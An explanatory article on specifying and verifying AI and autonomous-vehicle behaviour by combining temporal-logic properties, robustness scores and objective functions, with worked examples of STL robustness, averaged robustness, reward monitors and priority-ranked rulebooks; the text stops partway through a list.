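# Combining temporal-logic properties and objective functions in specifying and verifying AI system behaviour

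## What are the two ways of stating what an AI system should do, and why combine them?

A specification is a precise statement of what a system should do. Engineers need one before they can check a system, and for AI systems they mostly write it in one of two forms. A temporal-logic property is a formula about how a run of the system unfolds over time, such as "the car never touches a pedestrian" or "the robot eventually reaches its charging dock". A run either satisfies the formula or violates it. An objective function gives each run a number, such as fuel burnt or minutes taken, which the designer wants to minimise or maximise.

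Temporal-logic properties belong to formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies programs and circuits mathematically and proves things about them. Objective functions belong to optimisation and control, and machine learning relies on them. A self-driving car needs both, because a smooth ride can't make up for hitting people, and a car can obey every hard rule and still make its passengers sick. Most detailed attempts to combine the two in one specification come from automated driving, although the mathematics isn't specific to cars.

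### Temporal-logic properties

Both forms apply to a trace, the record of a system's states over time in one run. For a car, the trace might list position, speed and distance to the nearest object ten times a second. For a software agent, it might list messages, tool calls and changes to files.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from statements that are true or false at each step of the trace, such as "the light is green". It joins them with the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and adds operators for time:

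- Always, `G φ` (G for "globally"): φ holds at this step and every later one. Example: `G (not collision)`.
- Eventually, `F φ` (F for "future"): φ holds at this step or some later one. Example: `F at_dock`.
- Until, `φ U ψ`: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that. Example: `stopped U green`, the car stays put until the light changes.

"Until" can be stricter than a designer intends. Suppose an agent must not delete files until the user confirms, and someone writes `(not delete) U confirm`. If the user never confirms, the formula is false even if the agent never deletes anything, because "until" requires the confirmation to happen. The designer probably wanted the weaker version, which adds "or the agent never deletes at all". Small mistakes like this are common in specification, and a tool will check the formula as written even if it is the wrong one.

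Formulas can also contain other formulas. For example, `G (pedestrian implies F stopped)` means that whenever a pedestrian appears, the car stops at some point afterwards. The formula sets no deadline, so a car that stops an hour later satisfies it.

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds deadlines and lets formulas refer to measured quantities. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing driving systems, uses two of its operators. "Globally" over a time interval holds if the inner formula holds at every moment of the interval, and "eventually" holds if the inner formula holds at one or more moments of the interval. "Until" can also take an interval. STL replaces true-or-false statements with inequalities over real-valued signals. For example, `G≤60 (gap < 5 implies F≤2 (speed < 1))` means that during the first 60 seconds, whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead falls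 below 5 m, the car slows to under 1 m/s within 2 seconds.

Deadlines have a practical benefit too. No finite recording can refute a bare "eventually" about a run that might go on for ever, since the event could still happen tomorrow. An STL formula with bounded intervals has a definite verdict once the recording is long enough. (STL can also give a trace a number, its robustness, for how far it lies from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. For now only the yes or no matters.)

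### Objective functions, and agents that act under chance

An objective function takes a whole trace and returns a number, so it can rank traces from best to worst, whereas a formula only sorts them into two groups. Chang and colleagues measure discomfort by jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. They add up how much the car's acceleration changes from each step to the next over the run, and seek the smallest total. There is no built-in pass mark, so a total of 12 can be judged good or bad only by comparing it with the total for another trace.

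Machine learning usually builds the number up step by step, inside a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. For a car, the state could be its speed and the gap ahead, the actions could be "brake" and "hold speed", and the probabilities would cover what the driver in front might do. A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions: "brake if the gap is under 20 m, otherwise hold speed" is a policy. The agent collects a reward r at each step, and its discounted return is

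r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 for a collision 200 steps away counts as about 13 today. "Always" does not fade in this way: a collision at step 200 violates `G (not collision)` just as fully as a collision at step 1.

Because an MDP involves chance, one policy can produce many different traces. A yes-or-no property then has a probability of holding (the car keeps its distance on 99% of runs, say), and the objective has an expected value (an average jerk of 12, say). The probability measures how often the car behaves acceptably, while the expected value measures how well it does on average.

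### A car meets a stalled vehicle

Take a car that comes upon a stalled vehicle jutting into its lane. The designers have three rules, where "rule" covers an item in either form:

- Rule c, clearance: always at least 1 m from the other vehicle, `G (clearance ≥ 1)`.
- Rule l, lane: always inside the lane, `G (inside_lane)`.
- Rule j, jerk: minimise total jerk.

The car can brake hard, swerve, or drive on. The numbers in the table are illustrative. The table gives clearance and lane position at the worst moment of each run, because an "always" formula is false if its condition fails even once.

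| Trace | Manoeuvre | Smallest clearance | Lane position at worst | Total jerk | Rule c | Rule l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brakes hard | 2 m | 0.3 m inside the edge | 30 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| B | Swerves | 1.5 m | 0.6 m outside the edge | 12 | Satisfied | Violated |
| C | Drives on | 0.4 m | 0.3 m inside the edge | 3 | Violated | Satisfied |

When A is possible, the two formulas are enough to select it, because only A satisfies both. If the road is wet and the car cannot stop in time, only B and C remain. Each violates one formula, so "c and l" is false for both, and neither formula specifies whether leaving the lane is worse than passing too close to the other vehicle. Comparing the sizes of the violations doesn't help, because B is 0.6 m outside the lane and C is 0.6 m short on clearance. Most drivers would presumably choose B, which would mean they are using a ranking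 that neither formula contains.

Minimising jerk alone gives a worse result. Total jerk is 3 for C, 12 for B and 30 for A, so the planner would choose C, the closest pass of the three, even on a dry road with A available. A car that drove into the stalled vehicle at constant speed would have a total jerk of zero until the impact.

The three rules don't require the car to go anywhere, so a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies c and l with no jerk. Chang and colleagues add a progress rule, an "eventually" formula that requires the car to reach a target region. They also express lane keeping differently from the table, as an objective function that counts the time steps the car spends outside its lane. Designers can often choose whether to express a requirement as a formula or an objective.

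Such conflicts happen on real roads. Chang and colleagues describe a scooter rider who suddenly fell out of the bike lane onto the road ahead of a Waymo vehicle. The car could not both avoid the rider and stay in its lane, so it swerved into the lane on its left and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. They also describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road. They infer both priorities from what the cars did, and a priority inferred this way may not be one that anyone at the company chose, which is a fair argument for writing priorities down.

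### The mismatch between formal methods and machine learning

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked what it would take to give AI systems the mathematical assurance that chip designers already get for circuits. They listed specification as one of five challenges, partly because nobody can specify some components. For example, there is no formula for "pedestrian" in a camera image. They proposed specifying the whole system instead of the component. The requirement "keep a minimum distance from any object" is easy to state and doesn't mention the neural network that finds the objects.

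The October 2017 revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains that formal methods and machine learning state their aims in different languages. Researchers in formal methods write Boolean formulas, which map a behaviour to true or false, while researchers in machine learning write cost or reward functions. In lecture slides, Seshia asks his audience which of the two languages they speak. The paper's July 2020 revision adds that a system may have several objectives at once, some of which must hold together while others can be traded off depending on the surroundings.

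They argue for combining the forms because each is good at something the other does badly. Temporal-logic formulas compose, so two teams can write theirs separately and join them with "and", and the result means exactly that both hold. Cost functions are harder to combine, because their sum depends on the scale of each, and a large gain on one can offset a loss on the other. However, objective functions give optimisation algorithms a quantity to optimise, and they make finer distinctions than pass and fail.

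In 2016 the authors called for a move from yes-or-no verification to verification with numerical answers, partly because probabilistic models need it and partly so that designers could specify quantities to minimise. They pointed to STL and to weighted automata, state machines whose transitions carry numbers so that each run has a value. By 2020 they had expanded this into a "hybrid" specification, which a designer can write in two ways. The designer can use a single language that has both a yes-or-no and a numerical meaning, such as STL, or keep formulas and objectives as they are and place them in a common structure such as a rulebook, a set of rules with a priority relation between them.

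The version of *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 2022 kept both routes but changed the examples. It replaced STL with metric temporal logic, a close relative, and weighted automata with automata that have reward functions for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). The second change is more interesting because it introduces specifications that a learning agent can train on directly.

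All of these versions are research agendas, and none contains an experiment in which a hybrid specification beats a plain formula or a plain cost function. They therefore give better support for the claim that a gap exists than for the claim that a particular structure closes it. They also acknowledge that problems in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems largely shaped their views, but express the belief that the ideas apply more broadly.

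### Proof, falsification, synthesis and training

The requirements for a combined specification depend on how it will be used. Seshia's slides define a specification as what the system must or must not do, verification as why it does or does not meet the specification, and synthesis as how to build a system that meets it. Verification can mean a proof or only an intensive search for failures. In machine learning, specifications can also be used for training.

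Model checking, the standard method for verifying temporal-logic properties, can prove that a property holds on every run of a model. The checker takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample, a run that breaks it. For LTL, it turns the negated formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the violating traces, then searches for a trace that both the automaton and the model allow. If there is none, the property holds. Adding an objective changes the question, for instance to "what is the lowest expected cost of any policy that satisfies c and l with probability 0.99?"

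However, the proof covers only the models. Seshia and colleagues warn that for rush-hour traffic it may be impossible to list all the variables an environment model should contain, and that a model loose enough to include everything produces so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless. They add that many of the questions are probably undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. It is already undecidable whether a linear hybrid system, which mixes discrete switches with simple continuous motion, can reach a given state.

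Falsification searches for counterexamples instead of trying to prove that the system meets its specification. A program picks starting conditions, runs a simulation, checks the trace against the specification and uses the result to pick the next conditions. Seshia and colleagues describe this in their 2017 revision as turning verification into optimisation. It works best with a number to minimise, because a result of "satisfied" alone gives no guidance on which conditions to try next. Even if ten thousand simulations turn up no counterexample, the next one still could. With several rules, the people running the search also have to decide which failures they most want to find, which is again the question of B against C.

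In synthesis, an algorithm constructs a controller that satisfies a given specification. If the specification is "c and l", the algorithm may return any controller that satisfies both formulas, including one that brakes violently every time. With an objective, it can choose among the acceptable controllers. If no controller can satisfy both formulas, a plain synthesis tool reports that the specification is unrealisable. This result helps an engineer during design but doesn't help the car on the wet road, which still has to act.

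In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan writes that the designer usually encodes the aim as a reward for each transition between states, and an algorithm then trains a neural-network controller in simulation to maximise the expected reward. He argues that good rewards are hard to write by hand for long tasks, such as steering a car round a track with many turns, and that LTL is a much more natural way to state such tasks. Li, Klassen and colleagues likewise train agents directly from high-level task specifications, with no hand-designed reward function. Training uses the specification as a signal to learn from, but a policy with a high average reward may still violate the property on some runs, so someone has to check the trained policy separately.

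Interest in numerical assurance now extends well beyond vehicles. In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out research priorities for the safety of general-purpose AI after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They argue that methods that put quantitative bounds on risk could give AI the sort of safety assurance that jet engines and nuclear reactors have. Formal verification is the special case of these methods that gives a 100% guarantee under stated assumptions. They also acknowledge that nobody could give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems with the models and methods available at the time.

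A risk bound in their sense is a number attached to a property, such as "this failure occurs at most once in a million hours", rather than a penalty to trade off against others. The document is therefore an argument for quantitative verification in general, not for combining formulas with objectives in particular. Song and colleagues name some narrower targets for proof: code that an AI system has written, the scaffolding around a model, and the measures that contain it. These look more promising for temporal logic than a model's answers, because a file write or a network request is a definite event that a formula can refer to, while "a harmful answer" is as hard to define as "pedestrian" was in the camera image.

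## How is a temporal-logic property turned into a number, and an objective into a property?

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a near miss from a disaster. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (Fahrenberg, 2022) gives the example of a level crossing whose gates must close 60 seconds before the train arrives. A design that closes them 58 seconds before fails, as does one that closes them 1 second before. The paper proposes replacing the verdict with a distance, which is 0 for a design that meets the requirement, 2 for the 58-second design and 59 for the 1-second design. Robustness in signal temporal logic (STL) is similar, but it also grades the runs that pass.

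### The recursive definition of robustness

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) works out the definition for metric temporal logic. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) also gives a formula a real value, and extends the monitoring procedure to compute that value efficiently from a recorded trace.

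Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of formula φ at time t. The calculation starts with the inequalities inside the formula and works outwards:

- For an inequality `f ≥ 0`, ρ is the value of f at time t. In rule c, f is the clearance minus 1 m.
- For `not φ`, ρ is −ρ(φ, t).
- For `φ and ψ`, ρ is the smaller of the two values. For `φ or ψ`, it is the larger.
- For `G[a,b] φ`, ρ is the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all times t′ from t+a to t+b.
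- For `F[a,b] φ`, ρ is the maximum over the same times.
- For `φ U[a,b] ψ`, ρ is the maximum, over all t′ from t+a to t+b, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), the lowest ρ(φ, t″) for t ≤ t″ < t′).

"Until" is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a car must keep its speed under 2 m/s until the gap ahead reaches 10 m, and that in three samples its speed is 1, 1.5 and 1.8 m/s while the gap is 6, 9 and 12 m. The speed condition has values 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the gap condition −4, −1 and 2. If the switch happens at the first sample, the result is −4. At the second it is min(−1, 1) = −1, and at the third it is min(2, 1, 0.5) = 0.5. The best of these is 0.5, so the formula holds. (Fainekos and Pappas leave the present moment out of the inner minimum, a technical variant of "until".)

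The sign of ρ is sound, meaning that a trace with positive robustness satisfies the formula and a trace with negative robustness violates it. The proof shows that if the signs are right for the parts of a formula, they are right for the whole. An inequality `f ≥ 0` holds when f is positive and fails when f is negative. A minimum is positive only if every number in it is positive, which matches "and" and "always". A maximum is positive if at least one number in it is, which matches "or" and "eventually". "Not" reverses both the sign and whether the trace satisfies the formula. "Until" is built only from minima and maxima, so the same reasoning covers it.

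Zero is inconclusive. At a clearance of exactly 1 m, `clearance ≥ 1` holds and `clearance > 1` fails, yet both have robustness 0.

For the car and the stalled vehicle, rule l needs an inequality too. The natural one uses the distance inside the lane edge, which is negative when the car is outside. Both rules are "always" formulas, so the worst moment of each run supplies the number:

| Trace | Rule c | Rule l | c and l |
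|---|---|---|---|
| A (brakes hard) | +1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| B (swerves) | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| C (drives on) | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.6 |

Only A is positive in the last column, as it should be, but B and C still tie. A violation score that is zero for compliance is max(0, −ρ), which gives 0 for A and 0.6 for B and C.

Fainekos and Pappas also prove that, if the value of each inequality is a true distance to its boundary, any trace that stays closer than |ρ| to the original at every moment gets the same verdict. For A, this covers every run whose clearance and lane position stay within 0.3 m of A's. An engineer who can show that wind and sensor noise never push the car more than 0.2 m from its simulated path therefore needs only one simulation to cover all the runs they can produce.

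The number can understate how far a signal can move without breaking the formula. In one of their examples, a signal stays at 0, and the formula requires it to be always either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move by almost 2 in either direction and still satisfy the formula, but the recursion gives 1 because each half of the "or" has a value of 1. For formulas built from inequalities with only "and" and "always", they prove that the number is exact on any trace that satisfies the formula, so A's 0.3 is exact.

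The recursion adds information only when the property involves something that can be measured by degree. If the property is that a software agent must not delete a file before the user confirms, the recursion only returns yes or no as a number, because a file is either deleted or not.

### What a minimum leaves out

B and C tie because a minimum keeps only the worst number. B would score −0.6 whether it was 0.6 m outside its lane for a tenth of a second or for most of the run. A fourth run that left the lane by 0.6 m and passed 0.4 m from the stalled vehicle would also score −0.6, although it breaks both rules. Some designers therefore write violation scores by hand, for example by adding up the violations over time.

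Units cause a worse problem. Recording lane position in centimetres changes B's score to −60 and leaves C's at −0.6, although neither car has behaved differently. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) gives a similar example. A robot's position must exceed 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and its battery must exceed 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. At position 6, the combined robustness is 1 whether the battery is at 31 or 100, because the combined robustness is the smaller of the two margins and the battery's margin is never below 1.

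They conclude that the signals must be normalised to a common range. I think that's right but incomplete, because choosing the range is also a judgement.

Dividing clearance by 10 m and lane position by 2 m gives B a score of −0.3 and C a score of −0.06, so C, the near collision, now counts as the milder failure.

A minimum is also awkward to optimise. Improving any moment except the worst leaves the score unchanged, and the score has a sharp corner wherever the worst moment switches from one sample to another, so gradient-based methods struggle. Planners can instead use trial-and-error search or mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a robot task of just 15 steps, Mehdipour and colleagues needed 70 yes-or-no variables and 95 continuous ones, and had to make the robot's equations of motion linear.

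### Smoothing and averaging

One repair replaces the minimum with a smooth function that stays close to it:

min(a₁, …, aₘ) ≈ −(1/β) ln(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βaₘ))

Removing the minus signs gives the matching approximation for the maximum. The designer picks β, and a larger β makes the approximation more accurate. The error is at most (ln m)/β, because the sum lies between its largest term and m times that term.

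For A, whose two rules score 1 and 0.3, β = 10 gives 0.2999. With β = 1 the result is about −0.10, so a run that satisfies both rules gets a failing score. The smooth maximum errs upward, which is more dangerous because it can give a failing run a passing score. With β = 1, two values of −0.1 give about +0.59. Designers can guard against this by requiring the score to exceed the largest possible error, but that error grows with the length of the run. For a single "always" or "eventually" over 600 samples at β = 10, it can reach 0.64, which is larger than B's lane violation. Raising β shrinks the error but brings back the sharp corners.

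Another repair averages over time, so that the length of a violation affects the score. Mehdipour and colleagues cite several earlier variants that average for the temporal operators but keep the ordinary minimum and maximum for "and" and "or". A plain average would lose soundness. For example, if a car must always keep a minimum distance, and it has 1 m to spare in 99 samples but is 0.6 m too close in one, its average margin is +0.98 m even though it broke the rule.

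Their own arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness avoids this by using two formulas. Every part first gets a score η between −1 and 1. For "and" over m parts:

- If every part is positive, η = ((1 + η₁)(1 + η₂) … (1 + ηₘ))^(1/m) − 1.
- Otherwise, η = (1/m) × (the sum of the negative parts).

"Always" works the same way over the samples in its interval. "Or" and "eventually" mirror these rules. If any part is positive, η is the sum of the positive parts divided by m; otherwise it is 1 − ((1 − η₁) … (1 − ηₘ))^(1/m). A single failing sample makes "always" negative, so the sign stays sound. The score also reflects improvements in parts other than the worst. Under "always", values of 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.2, while values of 0.2 and 1 give 0.55, although the minimum is 0.2 in both cases.

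However, the score is no longer a margin within which disturbances leave the verdict unchanged, although Mehdipour and colleagues describe it as one. In the 0.55 example, a disturbance that takes 0.3 off the weaker part is enough to cause a violation. Averaging can also give the more dangerous failure a better score. Suppose that, out of 100 samples, B is 0.6 m outside its lane for 20 and C is 0.6 m too close for 5. Averaged over the run, B's violation is 0.12 m and C's is 0.03 m. If both distances are scaled equally, C gets the better AGM robustness score because its near collision was shorter.

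AGM robustness also changes the meaning of "eventually". Under the ordinary definition, a robot gets the highest possible score by touching the centre of a target region once. Under AGM robustness, it can raise its score by staying there. This suits a robot that should remain near a charging dock, but is less suitable for a car that should sound its horn once.

Staying longer in a region does help against noise. Mehdipour and colleagues simulated a robot that had to visit one region within steps 1–5 and another within steps 6–10. They computed one plan by maximising the smooth approximation and another by maximising AGM robustness, then added random noise to the control inputs across 100 simulations at different noise levels. The smooth plan failed 58% of the time and the AGM plan 41%. The task had only "eventually" requirements and no obstacle, so the experiment tested AGM robustness where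 extra time in a region is most useful. The result is weaker evidence about "always" rules such as clearance.

*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the method to continuous-time signals and proves that the sign remains sound. Ahmad (2026), in *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, built the method into a motion planner. On a task in which a wheeled robot had to visit regions in order and avoid an obstacle, two AGM-based planners reached scores of about 0.93 and 0.95, while a planner using the ordinary minimum ended at about −0.35, which means it failed the task. On a harder task with a robot arm, only one of the two AGM planners came close to the best attainable score. The two differ in how they balance several sub-goals, so averaging alone doesn't explain that planner's success.

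### Logics whose truth values are numbers

Robustness is computed from measured distances. Another approach assigns each formula a truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Almagor, Boker and Kupferman developed two logics of this kind from linear temporal logic (LTL).

The first, LTL[F], lets the designer add functions that combine truth values, such as a weighted average. If rule c has weight 0.8 and rule l has weight 0.2, and each is either true or false, then A scores 1, B scores 0.8 and C scores 0.2. This breaks the tie in favour of B, but only because the designer gave c more weight, and the score has the usual drawbacks of a weighted sum.

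Discounting LTL gives a lower score the longer a goal takes to reach. A discounted "eventually" multiplies the truth value at each step by a factor that shrinks over time and keeps the largest result. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a robot that reaches its dock at step 10 scores 0.35, and one that arrives at step 20 scores 0.12. Discounting also weakens "always". With a factor of 0.99 per step, a run whose only collision comes at step 200 still scores 0.87 on a discounted "never collide", much as a discounted return penalises a late collision less than an early one.

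The two approaches are related. In an earlier conference paper, Fainekos and Pappas say they borrowed ideas for their robust semantics from a quantitative version of LTL but left out its discounting.

Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use graded truth to train agents. Their logic is a quantitative LTL for finite traces, which suits training episodes that end. The value of "not p" is 1 minus the value of p, and "and", "or" and the temporal operators use minima and maxima, as in STL. One odd result is that if a statement is half true, joining it to its own negation with either "and" or "or" gives a statement that is also half true.

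The designer has to decide by hand how to score each basic statement. In Cartpole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the score for "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright, decreases steadily as the pole tilts, and reaches 0 at 0.209 radians (about 12 degrees). Any larger tilt also scores 0, so the score distinguishes good runs from barely acceptable ones but does not measure how badly a run failed.

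One method turns each formula into a reward monitor, a small state machine that tracks the run and gives a reward at every step. Its registers hold running values, such as the lowest value of "balanced" so far for an "always" formula. The reward is the formula's current value times a weight, which is 4 for "always balanced". If "balanced" goes 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, the rewards are 3.6, 2.4 and 2.4. The agent gets no extra reward for recovering to 0.8 because the minimum stays at 0.6, a familiar problem with minima. If a run violates a safety formula outright, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run. An ordinary true-or-false monitor gives no reward until the run reaches an accepting state, so the agent has little to learn from early on.

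They compared their monitors with true-or-false monitors and with each environment's hand-written reward in 12 small simulated environments. The measure was task completion, a score from 0 to 100% that the agent never saw, averaged over training. These are half of the results:

| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.07% | 4.84% | 94.77% |
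| Pendulum | 74.39% | 45.03% | 72.11% |
| Mountain Car | 39.82% | 37.04% | 42.28% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86% | 62.16% | 58.96% |
| Island Navigation | 96.81% | 76.37% | 76.72% |
| Conveyor Belt | 60.96% | 27.1% | 28.70% |

The quantitative monitor beat the true-or-false monitor in 11 of the 12 environments. The exception, Frozen Lake, is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the quantitative monitor consistently matches or outperforms the simpler one. The hand-written reward beat the quantitative monitor in nine environments. In their extended version, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) explain that simple distance measures work poorly in small grid worlds because they ignore obstacles, and that the benefit of quantitative monitoring depends on how well someone can grade the basic statements.

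The measure of success may also overstate the method's benefit. In Cartpole, task completion is the average of "balanced" and "reach goal", the same two graded quantities that the quantitative monitor rewards. The large gains on Acrobot and Pendulum are still good evidence that graded feedback can make training succeed when a true-or-false reward gives the agent almost no information to learn from.

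### From an objective to a property

To turn an objective into a property, the designer only needs to set a threshold. For example, "minimise total jerk" becomes "keep total jerk at or below 20" if 20 is the highest acceptable total. STL has no operator for adding up a signal over time, so the designer records the running total as an extra signal and requires it to stay at or below 20 throughout.

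| Trace | Total jerk | At most 20 | At most 10 | Robustness, threshold 20 | Robustness, threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | Violated | Violated | −10 | −20 |
| B | 12 | Satisfied | Violated | +8 | −2 |
| C | 3 | Satisfied | Satisfied | +17 | +7 |

With a threshold of 20, B and C get the same verdict, although B's total is four times as large as C's. With a threshold of 10, A and B get the same verdict. Only B's verdict changes between the two thresholds, although its driving is the same.

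The threshold also turns a preference into a requirement. When jerk was only something to minimise, A satisfied every formula in the specification despite its hard braking. With either threshold added as a third formula, none of the three runs satisfies the whole specification, even on a dry road where A is available. With a threshold of 20, each run breaks exactly one rule: A exceeds the jerk limit, B leaves its lane and C passes too close.

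How the designer sets the threshold can change what the rule measures. Chang and colleagues note that their lane-centring objective, which minimises the car's overall deviation from the centreline, becomes an STL formula if the deviation has to stay below a threshold over time. But whether the car satisfies that formula depends on its largest deviation, not its total deviation over the run. Suppose one car drives 0.3 m off-centre for 100 samples, and another is 1 m off for 10 samples and otherwise centred. Their summed deviations are 30 m and 10 m, so the second car does better on the objective, but only the first stays within a limit of 0.5 m at every moment.

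Using robustness instead of the verdict recovers the lost detail. For a limit on total jerk, robustness is the threshold minus the total, so it ranks the runs as the objective did and adds a pass mark at zero. The problem returns when the designer joins the jerk limit to the other rules with "and". With a threshold of 10, the combined scores are −20 for A, −2 for B and −0.6 for C, so C, which passes 0.4 m from the stalled vehicle, ranks first. Dividing the jerk score by 100 changes the combined scores to −0.2 for A and −0.6 for both B and C, so A, which brakes, ranks first instead.

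## How are outcomes ranked when the rules conflict?

On the wet road, B (which leaves its lane) and C (which passes too close to the stalled vehicle) tie when "and" joins the rules. Rescaling or weighting the scores only makes the choice between them implicit in a number. We can instead keep the scores separate and rank the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, give a general method for this, which they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy.

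### How a rulebook compares two traces

A rulebook contains a finite set of rules and a priority relation between them. Each rule gives every trace a violation score, which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. The score can come from an LTL formula, a hand-written measure or a model trained on driving data. Comfort and path length also count as rules, so a rulebook can include both properties and objectives. The priority relation is a preorder, so it can rank one rule above another, rank two rules equally, or leave them unranked relative to each other.

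Censi and colleagues advise designers to think about what the car should do once it has to break a rule. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit could score 0 if the car stays below the limit throughout and 1 otherwise, but then slowing down after exceeding the limit would not improve the score. If the rule instead scores the time spent above the limit, slowing down sooner improves the score. Multiplying that time by the largest excess speed also penalizes larger excesses more heavily.

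No trace is forbidden outright, because sometimes every option is terrible and the car still has to pick one. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who helped develop rulebooks, argues in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* that dividing goals into hard and soft constraints gives a car no guidance when it can't satisfy a hard one.

Trace x is at least as good as trace y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some rule of strictly higher priority. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, x is strictly better, and vice versa. If each is at least as good as the other, they have the same score on every rule. If neither is, they are incomparable. The benchmark software documented in ScenicRules' *Rulebooks* returns one of these four results for any two traces.

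For the car and the stalled vehicle, the violation scores are:

| Trace | Rule c (clearance) | Rule l (lane) | Rule j (jerk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (brakes hard) | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| B (swerves) | 0 | 0.6 | 12 |
| C (drives on) | 0.6 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the designers rank clearance (c) above lane keeping (l), and lane keeping above jerk (j). A scores worse than B on jerk but better on lane keeping, which has higher priority, so A beats B. B scores worse than C on both lane keeping and jerk but better on clearance, so B beats C. The car therefore brakes if it can and otherwise swerves.

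Now suppose the designers keep c at the top but don't rank l and j against each other. A scores worse than B on jerk, and B scores worse than A on lane keeping. Clearance is the only rule above either of these, and A and B tie on it, so neither can make up for its worse score and the two are incomparable. Both still beat C, because clearance has priority over every rule on which C does better. This rulebook rules out the close pass but doesn't settle whether a smoother ride can justify leaving the lane.

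Changing the order of two rules can change the path a car takes. Censi and colleagues used two rulebooks to plan a car's path past a stationary vehicle, differing only in whether clearance or lane keeping ranked higher. The car stayed in its lane and passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher, but crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance did.

### Why the ranking can't go in circles

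Some natural ways of comparing traces produce cycles. Suppose lower scores are better, and one trace beats another if it scores better on more rules. If P scores (1, 2, 3) on three rules, Q scores (2, 3, 1) and R scores (3, 1, 2), then P beats Q on two rules, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. None of the three is best, so a planner that keeps switching to a better trace will never stop.

Censi and colleagues prove that a rulebook can't do this, because its comparison is transitive: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. To prove it, suppose x scores worse than z on some rule r. There must then be a higher-priority rule on which x scores better than z. A compact version of the argument finds it in four steps:

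1. Take r and all the rules above it, and keep those on which x, y and z don't all have the same score. This collection includes r, because x and z differ on it.
2. Pick a rule m in the collection that has no other member of the collection above it. Such a rule exists because the rulebook is finite.
3. On m, x can't score worse than y. If it did, x would have to score better than y on some rule above m, and that rule would also be in the collection. For the same reason, y can't score worse than z on m.
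4. The three scores on m are not all equal, so x scores better than z on m. Since x scores worse than z on r, m can't be r, so it must be above r.

### Total orders and equal ranks

When every pair of rules has a strict priority, traces are ranked lexicographically. They are compared on the most important rule first, and on each later rule only if they tie on all the rules before it.

A weighted sum can't reproduce this ranking in general, however large the weights are. Suppose each metre of clearance violation has a weight of 1,000 and each metre of lane deviation has a weight of 1. A trace that passes 0.1 mm too close gets a total of 0.1, and a trace that strays 0.6 m from the lane gets 0.6. The first trace ranks higher because its total is lower, even though it breaks the more important rule. With a larger clearance weight, the same error still occurs for smaller clearance violations.

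Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, note that no single function preserves a lexicographic order in general, although most off-the-shelf solvers need a single number to minimise. They therefore round each score to one of a limited number of levels, write each level in binary, and join the digits into one number, with the most important rule first. With three rules and three binary digits per rule, for example, each rule has eight levels. One step on the top rule adds 64 to the number, while the two lower rules together can add at most 63, so they can never outweigh it. The drawback of rounding is that traces at the same level on a rule count as equal on that rule.

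Rules of equal rank are compared in the same way as unranked ones. If l and j have equal rank below c, A and B remain incomparable, because each does better on one of the two. The designer may merge rules of equal rank into one, but not unranked rules. The merged score has to get worse whenever one of the original scores gets worse and the other doesn't improve. A weighted sum with positive weights meets this condition.

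Merging brings back the need to convert between metres and jerk. If the merged score is l + w × j, A scores 30w and B scores 0.6 + 12w, so A wins when w is below 1/30 and B wins when it is above. The conversion applies only within the merged rule, and clearance still ranks above that rule, so no value of w lets C win.

### Changing a rulebook without overturning it

A rulebook can leave some priorities open, so different people can write it in stages. In the Iowa State article, the mathematician Konstantin Slutsky describes a law that puts avoiding harm to people and property first but doesn't specify whether staying in lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb. Each manufacturer could rank those two rules itself. This works only if the manufacturer's additions can't reverse a preference the law has already fixed.

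Censi and colleagues identify three operations that are safe in this sense:

- **Adding a priority.** If l and j are unranked, putting l above j makes A beat B, and putting j above l makes B beat A. Both still beat C in either case.
- **Merging rules of equal rank**, under the condition above.
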